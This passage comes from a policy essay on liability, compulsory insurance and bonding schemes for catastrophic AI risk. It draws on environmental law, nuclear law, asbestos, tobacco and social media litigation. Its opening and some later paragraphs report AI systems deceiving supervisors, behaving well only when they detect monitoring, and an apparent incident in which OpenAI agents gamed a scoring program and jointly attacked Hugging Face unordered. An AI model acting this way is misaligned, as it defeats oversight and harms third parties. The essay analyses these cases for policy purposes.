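Developers could also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the greater danger in place. The company in the clinical trial might block its system from recruiting patients but do nothing about the system's tendency to deceive its supervisors. Weil acknowledges that his proposal could fail in this way. His safeguard is the adjustment for how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk are connected, since a developer would gain most by fixing the problems common to both. But the adjustment applies only once an accident reaches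 court, so if the narrow fix works, no jury could consider whether a better one was available.

In his 2026 article, Weil is more optimistic about the overlap, arguing that tighter security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophic risk. He cites the Hugging Face attack as an example. His argument is convincing for escapes from a test environment, but less so for a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being monitored. Monitoring such a model may reduce the number of visible accidents more than it reduces the danger.

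The attack also shows how hard the probability would be to estimate. If a jury thought running those agents carried a one in a million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 million. At one in a thousand, it would be $1 billion. OpenAI's experts would say that the agents were acting only to fool a scoring program. The other side's experts would point to hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody had ordered. Weil says juries need not be accurate if they are not systematically biased and their awards roughly follow the risk. But errors do not cancel out when a defendant's assets are limited. If half of juries award a developer's victims $20 billion and half award $80 billion, the average award is $50 billion, but a developer with $50 billion pays an average of only $35 billion.

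Weil's main reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, even if nobody states it. A regulator deciding how strict to be must make the estimate before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine how a particular system failed. The regulator must also know which precautions would help.

Weil is right that a jury would have better evidence, but a regulator often needs a much less precise estimate. A $400 million precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring if it cuts the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points. An official who is confident that it does so doesn't need to know whether the total risk is 0.2 or 2 percent, whereas a jury's award would be ten times larger at 2 percent than at 0.2 percent. Weil's reply is strongest where nobody knows what precaution to require, and weakest where a precaution is well understood and cheap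 compared with the harm.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk without waiting for an accident. Developers would have to buy indemnity from the government, at fees that rise with the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including those at the developers, using Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards honest and careful answers. This would work even without near misses, but it would require a risk estimate for each developer when the evidence is poorest. Weil raises that objection to taxes on AI risk in general, arguing that an official who could measure a model's danger before release could simply decide whether to allow it.

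### The most optimistic developer

All of these schemes put a price on risk, but a developer can still misjudge how much risk it is taking. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who most overestimates what the item is worth. Suppose five developers are each considering the release of a similar model. Each would earn $400 million from the release and could pay in full for the $20 billion accident it might cause. Release is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is below 2 percent. The true chance is 4 percent, and the developers' estimates are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 percent. The developer that estimates 1 percent releases the model, even though the estimates are correct on average and the damages are set correctly.

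A mandatory precaution would bind that developer too, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues want regulation as well. Trout (2025) also lists the winner's curse, along with overconfidence, among the industry's distortions, and expects both to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. Weil told AXRP that the criticism is fair if liability is the only instrument. In 2024 he gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not really believe that AI threatened human survival.

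His answer is to make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that put the risk at 4 percent would charge at least $800 million for $20 billion of cover, and the optimistic developer could no longer make money from the release. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say the insurance has to rest on liability, because otherwise it is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they impose. It also has to be compulsory. In Shavell's 1986 example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

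Compulsory insurance replaces the developer's judgment with an insurer's, and insurers can be optimistic too. A developer that collects several quotes will prefer the cheapest, which may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Insurers would soon correct that mistake if claims were frequent, but not if the losses came from rare disasters. Trout (2025) would encourage a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it covers. Having a single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around, but a mutual would be owned by the same developers whose optimism caused the concern.

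The insurer must also be able to see what the developer does. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory cover makes firms more careful when premiums depend on the care they take, but generally makes them less careful when insurers cannot observe that care. He also finds that compulsory cover can keep firms out of the market when their work is worth its risks but they cannot afford the premium in advance. Weil (2026) says that if a developer has to change course because it cannot afford cover, the system is working. That does not necessarily follow for a small open-weight developer whose model mainly benefits other people. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is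 worth.

Weil's plan also relies on the government to set the amount of cover. In the 2024 interview, he proposed that a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and require that much insurance. In 2026, he proposes that the government set minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent, and he says that neither task requires expert judgment about which models are safe. But setting the minimums seems to require such judgment, because requiring $10 billion of cover for one model and $1 billion for another is a judgment about how dangerous each of them is. This is easier than writing a safety rule, since an official can set the amount without knowing how to prevent the accident. But if the official sets it too low, the optimistic developer can ignore any losses above it.

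For the largest catastrophes, no amount of insurance would be enough, because the insurer would go bankrupt too. Weil (2026) acknowledges that extreme, very unlikely losses would have little effect on premiums, since an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep "targeted public oversight" for risks that premiums do not reflect. Governments could also make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act.

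## Proof of funds in environmental and nuclear law

Some firms in oil drilling, shipping, waste disposal and nuclear power can cause more damage than they could pay for. American legislators have responded partly by letting the government collect from other companies connected with the harm, and partly by requiring money or insurance before hazardous work starts, a requirement called financial assurance. Both approaches are decades old, and economists have measured some of their effects.

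### Superfund

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The law makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. Liability is strict and retroactive, covering waste dumped before 1980. It is also joint and several, so the government can recover the whole cost from any one company if nobody can separate the damage each one did. Liable companies include the site's present owner, whoever owned or ran it when the waste was dumped, and firms that sent waste there.

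*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) gives an average cleanup cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. Suppose three companies used a landfill that costs that much to clean up. Two are bankrupt, and the third contributed a tenth of the waste. If the pollution is indivisible, the third company can end up paying all $43 million. This partly solves the problem of insolvent polluters, though it charges a solvent firm for other companies' waste. It also gives a wealthy company a reason to care whom it does business with. The equivalent for AI would let the victims of a bankrupt chatbot company recover all their damages from the developer of the underlying model.

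Joint and several liability is no help when the large companies go bankrupt too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of these claims. A trust fund pays when the polluter has no money or the EPA cannot identify the polluter. Taxes on oil and chemical companies originally financed the fund, but Congress let them lapse in 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022. General taxpayers supplied much of the money in between.

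### Money posted in advance

Financial assurance requires an operator to show in advance that someone will pay if it does not meet its obligations. This is often a surety company, which charges a premium and promises to pay a fixed sum if the operator defaults.

| | What the operator must show | Who checks | Who pays if that runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Insurance or another guarantee up to the ship's liability limit | Coast Guard | A federal trust fund financed mainly by a tax on oil |
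| Hazardous waste sites | Funds to close the site and look after it, plus cover for injuries to other people | EPA or a state agency | Superfund or the state |
| Texas oil and gas wells | A bond, letter of credit, cash deposit or approved plugging insurance | Texas Railroad Commission | The state, largely from industry fees |

Two details of these schemes matter for AI. A tanker owner loses its liability limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule, so the limit also rewards compliance. And a waste company with strong enough finances can pass a financial test instead of setting money aside. This saves a sound company the cost of a bond, but the assurance weakens if the company's finances later worsen. The test would be a poor model for AI start-ups, whose value could vanish in the same accident that produced the claims.

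### The Texas bond rule

Some of the best evidence on financial assurance comes from Texas. Oil and gas operators there have to seal a well with cement at the end of its life so that it does not leak into groundwater, but a company with no money could walk away. In June 2001 the Texas legislature extended an earlier, partial bond requirement to all operators. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had already assigned the renewal months. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare bonded and unbonded firms in the same month, because the firms had not chosen which group to be in.

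Many small firms left the industry. Roughly 10 percent of producers would normally have left in a year, and the rule raised that share by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left the year the rule came in, up from 17 percent the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7 percent. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, while a bond covering up to ten wells was $25,000. A firm with a good record could pay a surety company a small part of that each year, but a firm that no surety would back had to put up the cash itself.

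Environmental outcomes improved after the rule change. The number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain, because blowouts are rare and he could not match them reliably to individual firms. Violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out. This is what one would expect if the small firms had been ignoring damage they could not pay for.

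Little production was lost. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost output. Small firms sold many of their better leases as the deadline approached.

A surety company can drive out dangerous operators without the state having to identify them. This would work for AI only if the firms that cannot get cover are also the more dangerous ones. In Texas, surety companies could look up a driller's violations. AI developers have no comparable record, and the developer whose agents broke into Hugging Face was one of the largest. A bond requirement might therefore remove small developers mainly because they are small.

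The Texas rule also shows that a fixed sum can quickly become inadequate. Bonds depended on the number of wells, and operators with 100 or more had to post $250,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. One of them, Weatherly Oil & Gas, left 163 orphaned wells after filing for bankruptcy in 2019, according to S&P Global. A $250,000 bond provides about $1,500 per well for that many wells, but plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. By 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 orphaned wells, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported, and had passed another law to make owners plug old ones. Across the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, the money set aside covers less than 2 percent of the projected $151.3 billion clean-up cost, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

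Minimum bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land also became outdated. The minimum to cover all of an operator's wells in a state stayed at $25,000 from 1951 until a rule change in 2024. It is now $500,000, and officials can require more from operators with a history of violations, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). An AI insurance minimum could become just as outdated if it stayed the same for even five years.

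Requiring firms to post bonds for the full cost of plugging every well would not necessarily be right. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi and Cilento, 2026) examines a sample of clean-ups in six states that cost about $145 million and produced estimated benefits of only $30 to $40 million. The data are poor, and plugging the worst wells would usually be worthwhile. But a bond should reflect the harm a firm could do, and officials tend to base it on the cost of a standard remedy because that is easier to measure. For an AI system that can act across the internet, they would have no figure for either the potential harm or the cost of a remedy.

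### Moving the liability elsewhere

A company can also escape liability by putting dangerous work in a separate firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large claims encourages companies to split off their hazardous operations. Akey and Appel tested a related idea using the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which addressed when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary's Superfund clean-up.

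Before *Bestfoods*, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others protected the parent unless it had abused the corporate form. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that, apart from such abuse, a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting facility itself. Parents therefore gained protection where courts had used the broader tests, and little changed elsewhere. Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

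In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose 5 to 9 percent relative to other plants. The protected plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce waste. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from taking less care. The effect was concentrated among subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parent companies would otherwise have been most likely to have to cover their liabilities.

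An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, so most of these plants' pollution control evidently did not depend on the parent's liability. But federal rules on handling hazardous waste were in force throughout and did not prevent the increase, so regulation only partly substituted for the missing liability. A frontier developer that could put its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with little money would have a similar incentive, unless the law held the parent responsible or required insurance based on the tests themselves.

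Firms can also avoid cleanup costs by selling the hazard. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examined hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8 percent change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable tend to go to smaller firms. According to the NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a well that has stopped producing is 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than one that was never sold. Some sales have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. But transferred wells do not produce more overall, so the pattern is harder to explain by efficiency alone.

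The legal remedy is to extend liability to earlier owners and others with money to pay. Superfund does this with former owners. A court decision about oil fields in the Gulf of Mexico, under appeal when S&P Global described it, put costs on previous owners and insurers, including BP and Shell. Lenders can also influence how companies behave. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a 2008 ruling that made it harder for bankrupt companies to shed certain clean-up obligations, leaving less for their creditors. Borrowing became more expensive for the companies affected, and those close to bankruptcy polluted less. The AI equivalent of selling a well is transferring a model from the company that trained it to a smaller one that modifies and runs it. An insurance rule that covered only the second company would encourage such transfers.

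### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

A nuclear accident could bankrupt both the operator and its insurer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if they faced unlimited claims that nobody would insure. The act now provides compensation in layers.

The first source of funds is private insurance. Since January 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has required operators of large reactors to carry $500 million of cover for each site. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk.

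If claims exceed $500 million, all the operators of large reactors pay, whoever caused the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million due in any year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect. Operators pay nothing into this layer beforehand but must show the NRC that they could make the payments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $15.5 billion, and a surcharge for legal costs can add a little more.

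Liability stops at that limit. If an accident causes more damage, Congress has promised to consider whatever further action is needed to compensate the public, which could include new charges on the industry or public money. No fund has been set aside for this, so victims would depend on Congress to approve any further compensation.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion is split among reactors at $100 million each. The company whose reactor failed pays the same $100 million as a company with a perfect record. This layer is good at raising money for victims but does little to make the careless operator pay more. That operator's financial incentive to be careful comes mostly from the loss of its own plant.

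Shared liability gives nuclear operators a reason to monitor one another. Trout (2024) describes this monitoring in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. The utilities also have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. In one case, the institute told a utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes the monitoring only partly to shared liability. The operators also knew that an accident at one plant would damage public trust in all of them and that the government might impose tougher rules.

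### Fukushima

Under Japan's nuclear compensation law, the operator of a plant is strictly and exclusively liable, without limit. Tokyo Electric Power Company had to carry ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. In late 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, of which about ¥8 trillion was for dismantling the reactors. The required cover was less than 1 percent of the remainder, which was for compensation, decontamination and waste storage.

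TEPCO could not have paid the rest and stayed in business. In 2011 the government set up a public body to advance the money, which TEPCO and other nuclear utilities would repay over decades. It took majority control of TEPCO the following year. Victims received far more than TEPCO could have raised alone, but only because the state lent its credit. Costs outside the plant came to about ¥15 trillion, or about $100 billion, which is around six times what the Price-Anderson layers provide in the United States.

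Unlimited liability still mattered, because TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment and the company remains in debt to the public body, but the state still intervened. Trout calls it charity hazard when a company expects a government rescue to limit its losses. A government that depends on a frontier developer's systems might find it as hard to let that developer fail as Japan did with TEPCO, which supplied Tokyo's electricity.

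### A capped regime for AI catastrophes

Trout proposes adapting the nuclear arrangement for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute would define them, perhaps by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, whether chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were involved, or whether critical infrastructure was damaged. Ordinary law would still govern everything else.

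The developer would be strictly liable for these events, though it could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the developer's suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Exclusive liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to one policy, because a single accident cannot produce claims against a dozen companies they insure. Trout thinks developers are usually best placed to prevent these accidents, especially as systems need less human direction. This argument is convincing for an agent that escapes from a test, but weaker for a customer who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, since under exclusive liability that customer would owe the victims nothing. An AI developer can also lose control of an open-weight model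 on the day it publishes it, whereas a nuclear operator controls its plant until the plant closes.

The liability cap is the most disputed part. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can lose, so a cap well above those assets does not weaken deterrence, and compulsory insurance up to the cap strengthens it. He doubts that developers would take more care if the cap were much higher than, say, $200 billion. He thinks they would instead scale back their activity, and premiums would become prohibitive.

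Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, even if their rules have held the industry back, so nuclear liability can serve mainly to compensate victims. Since nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe, he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of even the worst outcomes.

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the cap. If a developer with $50 billion to lose were fully insured up to a $200 billion cap, it would pay, through its premiums, for far more harm than it could cover itself. A $20 billion cap would instead protect $30 billion that the developer might otherwise have lost. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* describes the Price-Anderson limit as the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry, and Trout believes a single company can buy at most about $20 billion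 commercially. Setting an AI cap by the nuclear method would thus produce the low cap that Weil fears. Trout's $200 billion cap would need either a much larger pool or the government as reinsurer. Any cap that also applied to punitive damages would limit Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses.

Government backing needs its own justification. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should underwrite private AI risks when AI's benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccination or renewable energy. But a state that would have to step in anyway, as Japan's did, might at least charge for the protection in advance.

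### What an AI scheme would have to replace

AI insurers lack the long records of past losses that insurers of ships and oil wells can draw on. Nuclear insurers also lacked such records in 1957, and Trout notes that they instead modelled how a reactor could fail. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can insure AI without a long record. However, nuclear engineers understood the physics of a reactor and could list most of the ways it might release radiation. Nobody can yet trace in the same way how a frontier model might come to attack a company without being instructed to.

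A radiation release also comes from a known site, and instruments can measure how far it spreads, yet deciding what counts as a catastrophe has still been difficult. Price-Anderson takes away some of an operator's defences only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission declined to do so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which was the worst accident at an American commercial reactor and led insurers to pay about $71 million. Trout's definition would be harder to apply because it includes events that could easily have been catastrophic. The Hugging Face attack caused modest losses, and lawyers could argue for years about whether it qualified.

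Sharing losses might give AI developers a stronger incentive than it gives nuclear operators. If five companies split a $50 billion loss equally, each would pay $10 billion, a fifth of the total, whereas the owner of one American reactor bears about a hundredth of the shared layer. But most nuclear utilities do not compete for the same customers, so they can more easily open their plants to one another's inspectors. Frontier developers compete directly, and inspecting a new model could reveal what a rival wants to know.

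All of these schemes also depend on a regulator that can stop the work. A Texas driller without a bond cannot renew its licence, and a reactor without insurance cannot legally run. A legislature that required AI developers to prove they could pay would have to decide when they must do so. Weil would apply the requirement when a company deploys a potentially dangerous system. That rule would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it internally. To cover such tests, the law would have to require proof of insurance before a developer trains or first runs a model, and let an official refuse permission without it.

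## Harms that appear late or are spread over many people

Insurance pays out only when somebody has a valid claim. As Shavell pointed out, harm often leads to no lawsuit when it appears late, cannot be traced or is thinly spread. Courts also do not treat some losses as injuries. Asbestos and tobacco cases show how American courts dealt with late harm. The most recent evidence on harm spread across a population comes from suits against social media companies.

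### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers once used in products ranging from ship insulation to hair dryers. People who breathe its fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer that kills quickly. Doctors usually diagnose these diseases 20 to 40 years after exposure.

White, in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, traces medical knowledge of asbestos's dangers to the 1920s. Around that time, insurers in the United States and Canada stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers. By the 1930s there were safer substitutes for many uses. American consumption still rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to a peak of 750,000 in 1974.

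Neither regulation nor liability did much to stop this. Most government safety programmes were voluntary, and some building codes required asbestos insulation in ventilation systems. Asbestos workers could not sue their employers. Their only remedy was workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for injuries at work, and asbestos producers had lobbied for low payments and strict eligibility rules. Johns-Manville, the largest producer, gave its workers medical examinations but did not tell those with asbestosis that they had it. People who installed another company's asbestos could sue the manufacturer, but they had to prove negligence, which White says was difficult however badly the manufacturer had behaved.

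Suing over asbestos became easier in the 1960s, as courts moved towards strict liability for dangerous products and researchers published independent studies of the harm. One study followed 370 insulation workers who had belonged to a union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, compared with a normal number of 60. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a user of asbestos products won damages from the large manufacturers for the first time. Over the next decade, 25,000 more suits followed, and they became more successful as lawyers found evidence that the producers had known of the danger since the 1930s.

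In *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) counted about 730,000 claimants and at least 8,400 defendants by the end of 2002. Businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, or roughly $29 billion. Defence costs took 31 cents, and claimants' lawyers and related expenses took 27.

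Much of the compensation was also badly targeted. People without cancer brought 90 percent of new claims, and some evidence suggests that most of them could still carry on their daily activities. White describes a settlement that paid claimants with the same disease $263,000 in Mississippi and $14,000 in Pennsylvania and Ohio.

At least 73 asbestos defendants had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. A bankrupt company typically handed its asbestos liabilities to a trust, which paid only a fraction of each claim's value. Lawyers therefore turned to solvent companies, which often had weaker links to asbestos. In states with joint and several liability, those companies could also owe the bankrupt firms' shares. People who had not yet fallen ill were in the weakest position, because a trust plan needed the support of 75 percent of current claimants but future claimants had no vote.

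### Whether the lawsuits made anyone more careful

An asbestos producer deciding in 1945 whether to warn its customers had little to fear from the courts. Suppose that using a safer material would have prevented $10 million of illness 30 years later, and that a court would have made the company pay for all of it. A company that discounts future costs at 7 percent a year would have spent at most $1.3 million in 1945 to avoid that judgment. If society discounts at 2 percent, preventing the illness was worth up to $5.5 million. The producers' actual incentive was even weaker, because the strict liability rules under which many claimants later sued did not yet exist.

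White nevertheless concludes that liability did more than regulation to drive asbestos off the American market. Producers started putting mild warnings on insulation in 1964, as the law began to turn against them. Consumption fell from its 1974 peak to about 25,000 tonnes in 1994. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration first limited exposure at about the time of *Borel*, so it is hard to tell whether regulation or liability started the decline. But the agency's limit was lax. A worker exposed at the level allowed from 1976 would breathe 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day, and the agency did not tighten the limit again until 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos in 1989, but a federal court overturned the ban two years later.

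Europe is a rough comparison. Asbestos regulation was weak there too, but lawsuits were much rarer. British claimants had less access to company documents than Americans did, and had to pay the other side's legal costs if they lost. Consumption fell more slowly in Europe than in America until European governments began to ban asbestos in the 1990s and exposure dropped sharply.

White also notes that in 1998 mesothelioma killed 1.85 people per 100,000 in Europe and 1.0 in the United States. The difference is weak evidence of litigation's effect, because most of those people would have inhaled the fibres between 1958 and 1978, largely before *Borel* could have had any effect. The consumption figures are more persuasive, and suggest that liability helped end asbestos use in the United States, though too late to prevent most of the exposure behind the claims.

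Any deterrence the asbestos lawsuits provided had weakened by 2002. By then the defendants included Gerber, the baby-food company, because it owned factories that contained asbestos. Carroll and colleagues warn that executives who think verdicts have little to do with their own conduct have no reason to change it.

In liability's favour, American courts acted on asbestos when regulators had failed to. But the courts took about 50 years from the first medical warnings, and more than half the money went on litigation. Legislation that sets the liability rules in advance, as Weil proposes, could avoid part of that delay for AI. Such legislation would have helped with asbestos, whose producers could reasonably expect to pay very little. It would help much less with an AI harm that took 30 years to appear, since few start-ups can expect to last that long.

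### Tobacco

Individual smokers sued cigarette companies for many years and lost. White attributes this to the warnings that Congress had required on cigarette packets. Juries thought the warnings were sufficient and that smokers had therefore accepted the risk. The mild regulation left cigarettes on sale and weakened the victims' claims.

In 1994 several state attorneys general sued the tobacco companies. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, worked less well when the plaintiff was a state. The states kept their initial costs low by hiring private law firms for a share of any damages. In 1997 and 1998 the industry settled with all 50 states for $246 billion over 25 years, or just under $10 billion a year.

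The states' lawyers in the tobacco litigation earned $13 billion, about 5 percent of the settlement. In the asbestos litigation, claimants' lawyers and related expenses took 27 percent of all spending. Fifty large claims are much cheaper to resolve than 730,000 individual ones. But the tobacco settlement money went to state governments, and smokers who wanted compensation still had to sue on their own.

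The tobacco suits offer some support for liability because they made the industry pay when Congress had relied largely on warnings, and they exposed the companies' internal documents. But as with asbestos, the industry paid only after decades of deaths. Individual claims failed even though the companies were few, rich and easy to identify. The suits that succeeded depended on public officials deciding to act, as regulation does.

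### Why courts reject claims over diffuse harm

A claimant must usually show that the defendant probably caused her own injury, which is harder than showing that it caused more injuries overall. Among the insulation workers in the asbestos study, 28 died of lung cancer when 2.5 such deaths would have been normal. About nine in ten of these deaths would not normally have occurred, so each family could say that asbestos was the probable cause. But if a product raises the expected number of deaths from 2.5 to 3.5, it kills one person, and the odds are still 2.5 to 1 that something else killed any particular victim. If the families have only statistics, they all lose. A product used by millions of people could therefore do great harm by making a common problem slightly more common, and its maker might never owe damages.

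Even when a type of product clearly caused the harm, the victim may not know who made it. White notes that families have generally lost suits against lead paint manufacturers because their homes had many layers of paint and they could not show which manufacturer's paint had caused the harm. Courts relaxed this requirement for asbestos, so a worker had to show only that a defendant's product had been present at the workplace.

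The harm must also be connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct, a requirement called proximate cause. Survivors of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022 and victims' families brought claims against social media companies, arguing that the companies had built addictive platforms that helped to radicalise the gunman. New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three in November 2026. The majority called the gunman's actions "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", according to The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*.

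Judge Caitlin Halligan, who was in the majority, wrote that users directly harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, unlike people those users went on to hurt. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, objected that the gunman could then sue over his own addiction while the people he shot could not (WXXI News, *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims*, 2026).

AI developers may find it harder than social media companies to argue that a crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many experts and the developers themselves have publicly warned that criminals could misuse AI. They also expect states to disagree about when a developer is responsible for misuse, as states have about gun manufacturers' responsibility for mass shootings.

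Negligence law also generally bars claims for purely economic loss, which could limit Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI. Suppose an AI agent wrecked a port's cranes by attacking their control software. The port could claim for the cranes, but a factory that had to close because its parts did not arrive would generally get nothing. The rule prevents one accident from leading to endless claims, but it also lets a developer ignore much of the cost of an accident that disrupts a whole economy.

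A claimant also needs standing, which usually means having suffered a concrete injury personally rather than sharing a grievance with the general public. This is presumably why Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told the court how the Hugging Face attack had harmed it.

### Class actions and market shares

A class action lets one case settle many people's claims, so even losses of $50 each can be worth pursuing. It worked for people harmed by Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. All twelve manufacturers contributed to a single fund, and nobody had to prove whose product caused a particular illness. Twenty asbestos producers negotiated a similar settlement in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court overturned it in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). After the court rejected another asbestos class settlement in 1999, 22 defendants quickly filed for bankruptcy.

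Class actions mainly solve the problem of small claims. If the defendants refuse to settle, class members still have to prove who harmed them. Market-share liability can remove that burden. Courts developed it for DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Several companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not show whose version their mothers had taken, so courts made each manufacturer pay damages in proportion to its market share.

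Market-share liability would give AI developers a weaker incentive to be careful. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and criminals use their models to commit $100 million of fraud. One model has poor safeguards and accounts for $90 million of it. Because damages are divided by market share, each developer pays $50 million. If the careless developer eliminated all the fraud committed with its model, it would prevent $90 million of harm but save only $45 million, since its bill would fall to $5 million. The careful developer pays $50 million even though its model accounts for only $10 million of the fraud. The approach is fairer when products are nearly identical and equally dangerous, but AI models with different safeguards don't meet that condition.

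### The social media suits

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had addicted her and contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

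The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies' negligence to be a substantial factor in the plaintiff's illness. She did not have to prove that the platforms were its only cause. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll, which makes feeds endless, to avoid Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

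The trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside, and both companies appealed. Meta had argued that Section 230 should defeat the claim because K.G.M. was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. If the appeal court agrees, many similar suits could fail. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that, in separate litigation, a federal appeals court said in August that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued.

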